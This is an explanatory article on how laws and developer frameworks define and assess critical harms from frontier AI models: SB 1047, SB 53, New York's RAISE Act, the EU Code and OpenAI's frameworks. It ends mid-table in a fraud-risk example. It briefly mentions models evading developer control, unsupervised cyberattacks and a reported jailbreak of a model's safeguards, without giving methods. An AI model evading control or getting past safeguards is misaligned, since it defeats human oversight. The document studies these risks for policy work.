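# Critical harms from frontier AI models: how they are assessed and why experts disagree about them

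## What counts as a critical harm?

In AI regulation, a critical harm is harm above a stated level of deaths, injuries or damage that an AI model causes or materially enables. The term is used in debates about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. The same model can draft letters, write software, explain chemistry and, given the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer without supervision. Since 2024, legislators in California and New York, the European Commission and AI developers have published definitions of the harms they consider grave enough to need special precautions. These definitions have much in common, but they set different thresholds for deaths and financial damage and differ on what the model must have done, so the same event can be a critical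 harm in one document but not in another.

California and New York identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in the developer's later modifications. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had the same threshold but also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also covered smaller models that a developer had spent more than $5 million training on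 a frontier model's output. Computing power is an imperfect proxy for ability, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

### Causing a harm and enabling one

A frontier model can cause a harm by its own actions, for example by breaking into other computers over a network while unsupervised. It can also materially enable a harm, which means that it contributes substantially to damage done by a person or another AI system, for example by giving a would-be poisoner working advice. Assessing an enabled harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, because some people who use one to do harm would have succeeded anyway.

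The baseline for the comparison is what the same people could do without the model, for instance with an internet search. Uplift is the improvement over that baseline when they have access to the model. Suppose a hundred people who know nothing about appliances each try to mend a leaking washing machine using a search engine, and forty succeed. Another hundred similar people can also ask an AI model, and fifty-five succeed. The baseline is then 40 percent and the uplift is 15 percentage points. If both groups could easily have found the manufacturer's manual, and it contained everything the model told them, the uplift might have been zero, however accurate the model's answers. A professional repairer would have gained little from the model with or without the manual. A figure for uplift is therefore meaningful only with a description of the people and the other resources they had.

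General-purpose models are harder to assess in this way than a drug or a nuclear reactor. A drug has a stated use and dose, and its manufacturer can try it in a defined group of patients. A reactor stays in one place, and its engineers can work through how its components might fail. A frontier model has no single use, and most of the microbiology that helps a vaccine researcher would also help someone planning an attack. The model also changes after its developer has tested it. SB 1047 called this "post-training modification", which covered further training, access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for such changes by treating a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. Some harms are hard to test for at all. According to the same document,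 nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

### The definitions side by side

The New York law exists in two versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She objected that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes addressed this by aligning the law with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

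The European Union uses the term "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) is a voluntary document meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to keeping the systemic risks from their models "acceptable", according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. European law does not define the term by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

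OpenAI has two definitions. The older one is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which abilities to watch and when to add safeguards. The newer one is in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy both the Californian law and the European Code.

| Source | Term and level | Kinds of harm | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm: "mass casualties", with no number, or at least $500 million in damage | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, if mass casualties result; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute; harm unconnected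 with the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model |
| AGORA, text of California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of developer or user | Information publicly accessible in substantially similar form, other than from a foundation model; lawful activity of the federal government; combined software, as above |
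| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | Critical harm: 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | CBRN weapons; conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Harm by an intervening person, unless it meets three conditions; no exclusion for public information |
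| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Catastrophic risk: as in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| European Commission, Code of Practice (2025) | Systemic risk: no figure | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No list of exclusions like California's |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Outcomes that people could already bring about without frontier AI; harms that are neither immediate nor beyond remedy |
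| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk: includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | None in the definition |

Under the Californian definition of catastrophic risk, the deaths, serious injuries or losses must arise from an incident in which the model does one of three things. A model that gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, for example, poses a catastrophic risk only if that help could foreseeably contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in losses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the level of damage and the three kinds of conduct as if they were four alternatives, any of which would be enough. CalMatters writes "death or injury", leaving out the requirement that injuries be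 serious.

New York's amendment widened the definition of critical harm by lowering the casualty threshold from one hundred to fifty-one. It also narrowed the definition by replacing a general reference to crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence with a cyberattack and four named crimes. Reckless manslaughter by an unsupervised model would fit the earlier wording but is not one of the four crimes, although a lawyer might still bring such a case under the new definition by showing that the model had evaded its developer's control.

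The largest gap in the table is between two OpenAI documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says it set a high bar in the Preparedness Framework so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. The Preparedness Framework also has five tests for deciding which dangers to track most closely. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to the harm, evaluators must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost without frontier AI. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes harms that build up slowly. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic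 risk differently, because this one is meant to meet legal requirements and the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach.

That approach is under revision. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses "Critical" for a level of capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop, so a model can reach the threshold without any critical harm having occurred. Astra met it because OpenAI judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each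 step.

### Public information and the choice of baseline

The exclusions for public information are, in effect, baselines written into law. Legislators did not want to hold a model responsible for material that a person could have found in a library. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from anything other than a "covered model", meaning a model above the bill's size threshold or a derivative of one. Information available from a smaller chatbot would therefore not have counted against a larger model. Under SB 53, the other source must be something other than a foundation model of any size, so a developer cannot defend its model by pointing to a weaker one that gives the same answer. However, the enacted text no longer mentions an ordinary person. Material in a specialist journal that few people could find or follow is arguably "publicly accessible", though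 a model that explains it step by step may not be providing it in "substantially similar form".

OpenAI uses a fixed date as its baseline. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. If each new model were compared only with the one before it, a developer could release five in a row, find a small uplift each time, and never notice that the fifth gave people far more help than anything they had at the start. A fixed date prevents this, but over time the comparison becomes a worse measure of how much danger a new model adds to a world in which others are already available.

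### One attack under seven definitions

A hypothetical case shows how much these details matter. A criminal gang attacks a Californian electricity company by following precise instructions from a frontier model, which the gang could not have found elsewhere. Several cities lose power for two days. Nobody dies, and the damage comes to $700 million.

Under SB 1047 this would have been a critical harm, because the model gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure and the damage is above $500 million. Under SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act, the damage is $300 million below the threshold. It is also far below a severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since the loss is less than one percent of $100 billion, a generous reading of "hundreds of billions". The classification is less certain under OpenAI's newer framework, which uses the billion-dollar figure as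 an example of what systemic risk includes, not as its lower limit. The European Code has no figure, so the developer would have to judge whether the risk of an attack of this size on a power supply had been acceptable.

If the damage were $1.4 billion, the attack would still fall outside SB 53's definition. The law counts a cyberattack only if the model itself engages in it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and in this case the gang was in charge throughout. Expert-level assistance from a model counts only when the result is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so helping someone break into a power grid is not covered. The same is true under both versions of New York's law. This exclusion seems at odds with SB 53's opening findings, where the legislators list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that concern them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance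 Framework describes cyber offence more broadly than SB 53 does, since it includes lowering the barriers for malicious people.

If the gang had instead given the model a target and left it to run unsupervised, all the state texts would count the $1.4 billion attack. The answer is less clear if a gang member checks in once a day and approves the next stage. That is some oversight, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether it is "meaningful". They would also have to decide which losses count. SB 53 covers damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property, but much of the cost of a blackout is business that never took place. A company's lawyers could argue that lost sales are not lost property and that the true figure is well below $1 billion.

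The ranking is different for a case with deaths. Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon whose release kills seventy people and seriously injures ten. That meets the thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, but not in the RAISE Act as first signed, which required a hundred casualties or a billion dollars in damages. Under SB 1047, the strictest of the state texts on money, the result would have depended on whether seventy deaths were judged to be "mass casualties". None of the seven definitions is stricter than all the others in every case.

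### "Single incident" and "materially"

The Californian definition, and now New York's, uses the expression "single incident", which SB 53 does not define. If ten thousand copies of one model, all running unsupervised on the same night, each stole $150,000, the total would be $1.5 billion. That would exceed the threshold if the night counted as one incident, but if each copy's theft were a separate incident, none would come close. The same difficulty arises if a gang uses an unsupervised model for fifty attacks over three months, at $30 million each. An epidemic is an easier case, because deaths spread over months and continents may still result from one release.

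MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would probably have covered the thefts and the fifty attacks. SB 1047 also referred to a "series of cyberattacks", and the first RAISE Act did not require a single incident. California lowered SB 53's casualty threshold during drafting, from more than 100 people to more than 50, according to California State Assembly analyses of the earlier and later versions. One disaster can therefore trigger the enacted law more easily than it could have triggered the draft, but the law is harder to trigger with many smaller events.

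"Materially" is the harder of the two. The definition of catastrophic risk requires both that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and that the model "materially contribute" to the deaths or losses. Whether a risk is material depends on its probability. Most people who insure buildings or license reactors would consider a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a thousand deaths material, but the Act gives no figure. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether such a chance is worth reporting, and they could also disagree about whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

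Whether a model's contribution is material depends on uplift. Suppose a gang had a 40 percent chance of success without the model and 55 percent with it, the same 15-point increase as in the washing-machine example. One could call the contribution material because, across many such gangs, the model adds 15 successful attacks for every 100 attempts. One could also call it immaterial because any particular successful attack would probably have succeeded without the model (40 of every 55 would have, if the model never hinders anyone). The first way of counting suits a developer, who has to decide about a release before there is any particular attack to examine. A court looking back at one disaster may be more inclined to the second.

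The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closest to settling the point. When a person's actions came between the model and the harm, it held the developer's activities responsible only if they were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through other designs, security measures or safety protocols. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this standard narrower than California's, and it is, because few individual crimes are the *probable* consequence of releasing a model that millions of people use. The amended definition has no such test, only the word "materially", although Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the Act, which it might use to clarify the word.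 California has made less provision for this. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk".

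## What must a developer show about these harms?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators considerably changed what they asked developers to do and show about critical harms. Under the first drafts of California's SB 1047, a developer could certify that it had ruled out certain dangerous abilities in its model. The laws California and New York later enacted require the largest developers to publish a plan for handling the danger, follow it, and tell the truth about the results.

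A safety certification is a formal statement that a model or its developer meets a stated safety requirement. It may confirm only that the developer followed its procedure. A stronger certification confirms that the assessment was sound, meaning good enough to detect the danger, and a still stronger one confirms that the model is safe. A developer can follow its procedure exactly and still use tests that would never reveal the danger.

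### Ruling out a hazardous capability

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 initially centered on a claim about what a model could do. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, describes the version of March 20, 2024. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that someone could use to cause a critical harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and account for what the model might be able to do if other people modified it after training.

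A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and explain its basis. The developer was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the model against theft, could shut it down, and had a written safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and consider again whether it could make the determination. If it still could not rule out a hazardous capability, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

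A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", arguing that the bill required the determination before training, but a developer has to train a model before it can test it. The committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make the determination. The staff expected most developers to conclude that they could not, and to train their models under the safeguards. The California Legislature's April draft also let a developer make the determination in advance if it expected the new model to be no more capable than an existing one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a positive determination. That would have helped a company building a cheaper equivalent of an existing model, but not a company trying to build the most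 capable model in the world, which was the case that worried the bill's supporters.

Later that spring, California legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The June 5 draft also changed the standard. The developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than reasonably exclude the possibility of such a capability. It said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Developers without an exemption had to certify their compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury.

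The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption within the month. Its analysis for a June 18 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called it confusing that developers should assess a model "before it exists", and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's objection with apparent approval. The committee also reasoned that, because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them on the developer's word alone. The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to assess it and, from 2028, barred anyone from releasing one without a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor.

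### The duty of reasonable care

The bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This duty concerned the developer's conduct, and the bill no longer required assurance about the model itself. Suppose a company tests a model for six months by the best methods available and finds nothing alarming, but a year later a user discovers how to make the model give expert help with a chemical weapon. The company might still have taken reasonable care, even though a statement that the model had no hazardous capability would have been false from the beginning.

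Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for others to repeat them. The California Legislature listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for judging whether a developer had been careful enough: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of other companies with similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The comparison with other companies has a weakness in a young industry, because a developer with poor tests looks careful if its competitors' tests are no better.

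Outside audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the June proposal, but a developer no longer needed an auditor's certificate to release a model. The auditor had to sign a yearly report on the developer's compliance and internal controls, but did not have to say that the model was safe. A senior company officer also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The officer had to describe the critical harms that the model might cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would be insufficient *even if the company complied with it*. Such a statement records the company's remaining doubts, which a certificate of safety would tend to hide.

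The bill kept one requirement about the model itself. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, however careful the developer had been. The bill gave no probability at which a risk became unreasonable. The developer would have made that judgment first, and a court might have reconsidered it later. If a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that just met the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

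### Can anyone certify the absence of a harm?

Opponents argued throughout the bill's passage that it required the impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) recounts that researchers at Caltech called the confidence the bill demanded "virtually impossible". Other critics said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could ever lead to catastrophe. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" and many inconceivable ones, including harms caused by other people using the model.

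The exaggeration has a good argument behind it. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure to find one is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have asked in the right way or given the model the right tools. Even when they have, if they make 300 independent attempts to obtain dangerous help and every one fails, they can be only about 95 percent confident that fewer than one such attempt in a hundred would succeed. A million attempts by users could still produce nearly ten thousand successes. Testers can lower that limit by making more attempts, but only for the kinds of attack they have thought of. The argument is strongest for harms that nobody yet understands, because testers cannot design a test for a route to disaster they have not imagined.

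The bill's defenders replied that it required reasonableness and never proof. Brookings points out that the bill already contained the June wording, which explicitly did not require certainty, when the Caltech researchers published their letter. According to the blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the standard by August was the ordinary one in common law, and nobody would have to prove anything or prevent every harm. Engineers and doctors already work under such a standard, which does not require a surgeon, for example, to guarantee that the patient will live.

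This answers the charge that compliance was impossible under the later drafts, but it is less convincing for the versions before June. Those versions required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model even came close to a dangerous ability, allowing for later modifications. That is a demanding standard, and the critics' description of it was close to accurate. Appealing to reasonableness also leaves unclear how much testing is enough. The Senate committee's staff acknowledged that the language was "arguably overly vague", and that the word "reasonable" appeared in so many of the bill's standards that it might be hard to interpret. A surgeon's care can be compared with a long record of other operations, but in 2024 there was no comparable record of frontier models and the disasters they had or had not caused.

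Brookings judged that changing "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" would have made developers' legal position clearer, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years, but that the new standard probably demanded less rigour about safety. That seems right, since "reasonable assurance" required some confidence in a conclusion about the model, while a developer can take reasonable care and still be very unsure about it.

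The penalty of perjury caused a separate dispute. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse of their product. Wiener answered that "good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that incorrect predictions about a model aren't either. In California, people commit perjury only if they wilfully state something they know to be false. The March draft also protected a developer that made an honest error in its determination before training, if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Some observers still worried that an ambitious prosecutor might threaten a company with a charge. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the legislature removed both the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division in its last round of amendments, leaving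 civil liability for false statements. Brookings thought the change might make little difference in practice, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions.

The late amendments also limited when the state could act. The bill's text required harm or imminent danger for the largest civil penalty, but listed injunctions separately, without that condition. A judge might therefore have been able to order a careless developer to change its practices before anyone was hurt. Brookings describes a slightly stricter limit, under which the Attorney General could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent, a change that the AI developer Anthropic had requested.

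### The governor's reasons for the veto

The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. Because it applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. These reasons had little to do with certification. He did not say that the bill's standard was impossible to meet, and he did not mention perjury or the audits.

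The objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones implies that a law should cover more models, while the objection that a large model's everyday functions do not deserve strict rules implies that it should apply to fewer situations. A regulator could do both by looking at how people use a system instead of how much it cost to train, which appears to be what Newsom had in mind. This approach is sensible for software that approves loans or reads X-rays, but it works less well for critical harms, because a developer releasing a general-purpose model does not know which of its millions of users will ask for help with a weapon.

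Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. A year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, much of which requires developers to disclose that kind of evidence.

### What the law requires now

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what measures it takes against them, and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment and the extent of outside involvement. It must also send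 California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

The law does not prescribe how low the risk must be. A company could comply by adopting and faithfully following a framework that tolerated a good deal of danger. But it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception writes into the statute something like Wiener's answer to critics of the perjury clause. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, far below what SB 1047 would have allowed for the most expensive models.

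When Governor Hochul first signed New York's RAISE Act, it prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. The amendments of March 2026 removed the prohibition and replaced most of the Act's other duties with versions of California's. One difference is that New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. When the amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, neither state will have a general ban on releasing a frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Somebody harmed by such a model could still sue under ordinary negligence law, but that protects only people who survive and can show what caused their injuries.

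The European Code of Practice requires more of the developers who sign it. A developer must first identify the systemic risks its model might pose, including the four the Code names. It then describes scenarios in which each could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It compares the result with criteria it set in advance, leaving a margin for error, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Finally, it sends a report on the model, with its reasoning and evidence, to the European Commission's AI Office. Independent evaluators must normally examine the model too, unless, for instance, the developer can show that a similar model has already been found safe enough.

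In Europe, a developer must reach a conclusion about the model and justify it to officials, but the developer still sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. Two companies with identical models and test results could therefore reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code.

| Text | That the developer followed its procedure | That the assessment was sound | That the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
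| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | Yearly certificate of compliance, for models without a positive safety determination | Test methods and results go to the state if the developer makes the determination after training | Developer certifies that it can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
| SB 1047, as passed | Yearly outside audit and an officer's signed statement | Test records that others can repeat; officer assesses whether the protocol may be insufficient | No certificate, but no release if the risk is unreasonable |
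| SB 53 | Developer must follow its own published framework | Published summary; no compulsory outside check | No requirement |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Developer must follow a written safety protocol | Test records that others can repeat | No certificate, but no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | No requirement |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer must follow its own framework, which it sends to the AI Office | Full report to the AI Office; independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer must judge the risks acceptable before release |

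### Outside auditors and verifiers

The developer makes most of the judgments in the table. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024 that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It recommended that the state or state-certified auditors check compliance. Illinois has included audits in SB 315, starting in 2028.

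An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who compares a company's records with its published framework can confirm that the company kept its promises. To judge the quality of the assessment itself, the auditor would need access to the model, people able to test it, and a standard for good testing. An audit of the developer's records could be accurate and still miss a dangerous ability that the developer never thought to look for.

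Some proposals would give this work to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government approves to check developers or their models against a safety standard. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and given the developers of certified systems some protection against claims for injury or damage. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct.

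The scope of a certificate matters much more when the certificate brings legal protection. If a verifier has confirmed only that a company followed its procedure, and the procedure fails to prevent a disaster, a company shielded from liability would owe the victims nothing even though nobody checked whether the procedure was adequate. A developer would reply that without some protection it has little reason to invite outsiders to look for faults. Both points are fair, and they suggest that the protection should cover only what the verifier checked.

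### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US federal government took a different course at the start of June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and frontier models. The order directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity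 and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order gave agencies until August 1 to design this voluntary arrangement and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing.

Less than two weeks later, on June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by cutting off every customer. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company then disabled both models completely. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter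 imposing the ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it test the safeguards for a total of thousands of hours before the release, without finding a method that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had a great deal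 of money at stake, and the government did not publish evidence that could be used to check its account.

Anthropic's defence resembles the objection to SB 1047's early drafts. The company suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies could release almost no new frontier models. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but said the directive did not meet that description.

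In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter post that he said did not represent OpenAI's views, a former White House staff member who had worked on the administration's AI strategy argued more broadly that the executive order had in effect created a licensing system. He said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. OpenAI appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. A standard was reportedly in preparation, but since the executive order relied on classified testing, it was unclear whether developers or the public would ever see it.

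He accepted that the government's fears about frontier models were legitimate, but disagreed about how a developer could address them. In his view, a company learns which safeguards work partly by watching large numbers of people use the model. If he is right, a regulator who demands complete evidence of safety before release is demanding something no developer can provide. This argument supports gradual release more strongly than immediate general access, particularly where a single failure could kill many people.

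He also predicted that the government would refuse every request for general release until it had a standard. This was too pessimistic, or at least too simple. On June 30, a month before the voluntary framework was due, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The notice, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, did not explain why the department had lifted the controls, so other developers could not learn from it what evidence to bring.

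## How do assessors get from an ability to a harm?

Most of the evidence developers use in release decisions comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. A developer might report, for example, that a model solved 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises. Nobody could tell from that figure how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack, or how much the victims would lose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that evaluation results alone cannot express risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to combine them with other evidence.

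Assessors try to connect an ability to a harm with a threat model, which describes who or what could do harm with or through an AI model, by what route, and what stands in the way. A threat model becomes a risk model when assessors add estimates of likelihood and severity to its steps. The European Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the phrase, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus among specialists on what it should mean.

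### From hazards to steps

Assessors begin by listing hazards, which are abilities or conditions that could lead to harm. Engineers in other industries have structured ways of doing this. In a hazard and operability study, they go through a system part by part, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to consider what would happen if a flow or a temperature departed from its design value. In a fishbone analysis, they start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. These techniques are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no design value for most of what people do with it. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less attention to the tools and access it has. Tools and access matter because the same model presents a different hazard when it controls a bank account than when it can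 only answer questions.

Assessors next develop a threat model, a term that can mislead because it has two meanings. In cybersecurity, a threat model usually describes threats *to* a system, such as people who might break into it. In discussions of frontier AI, it often describes threats the system poses to everyone else. A company could have an excellent threat model of the first kind without having one of the second.

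Assessors then break the route to harm into steps that an expert can estimate, and they have to judge how small to make those steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that small steps are easier to estimate and to match with particular tests, and that they show where a defence would help most. But a specific series of steps leaves out other routes to the harm, which an expert answering a broader question might have allowed for without thinking about it. Small differences between experts' estimates also compound over a long chain. If one expert gives each of ten steps a 90 percent chance of success and another gives each 80 percent, their estimates for the whole chain are about 35 percent and 11 percent.

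### The formula and an example

For harms that people bring about deliberately, the basic calculation is:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

Each p is the probability that one step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Assessors calculate the result twice, once assuming the actors have no AI model (the baseline) and once assuming they have one. The difference is the model's contribution.

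Suppose criminal groups attempt a kind of online fraud with three steps. They must reach a suitable victim, persuade the victim to pay, and receive the money before a bank stops the payment. The figures below are invented.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
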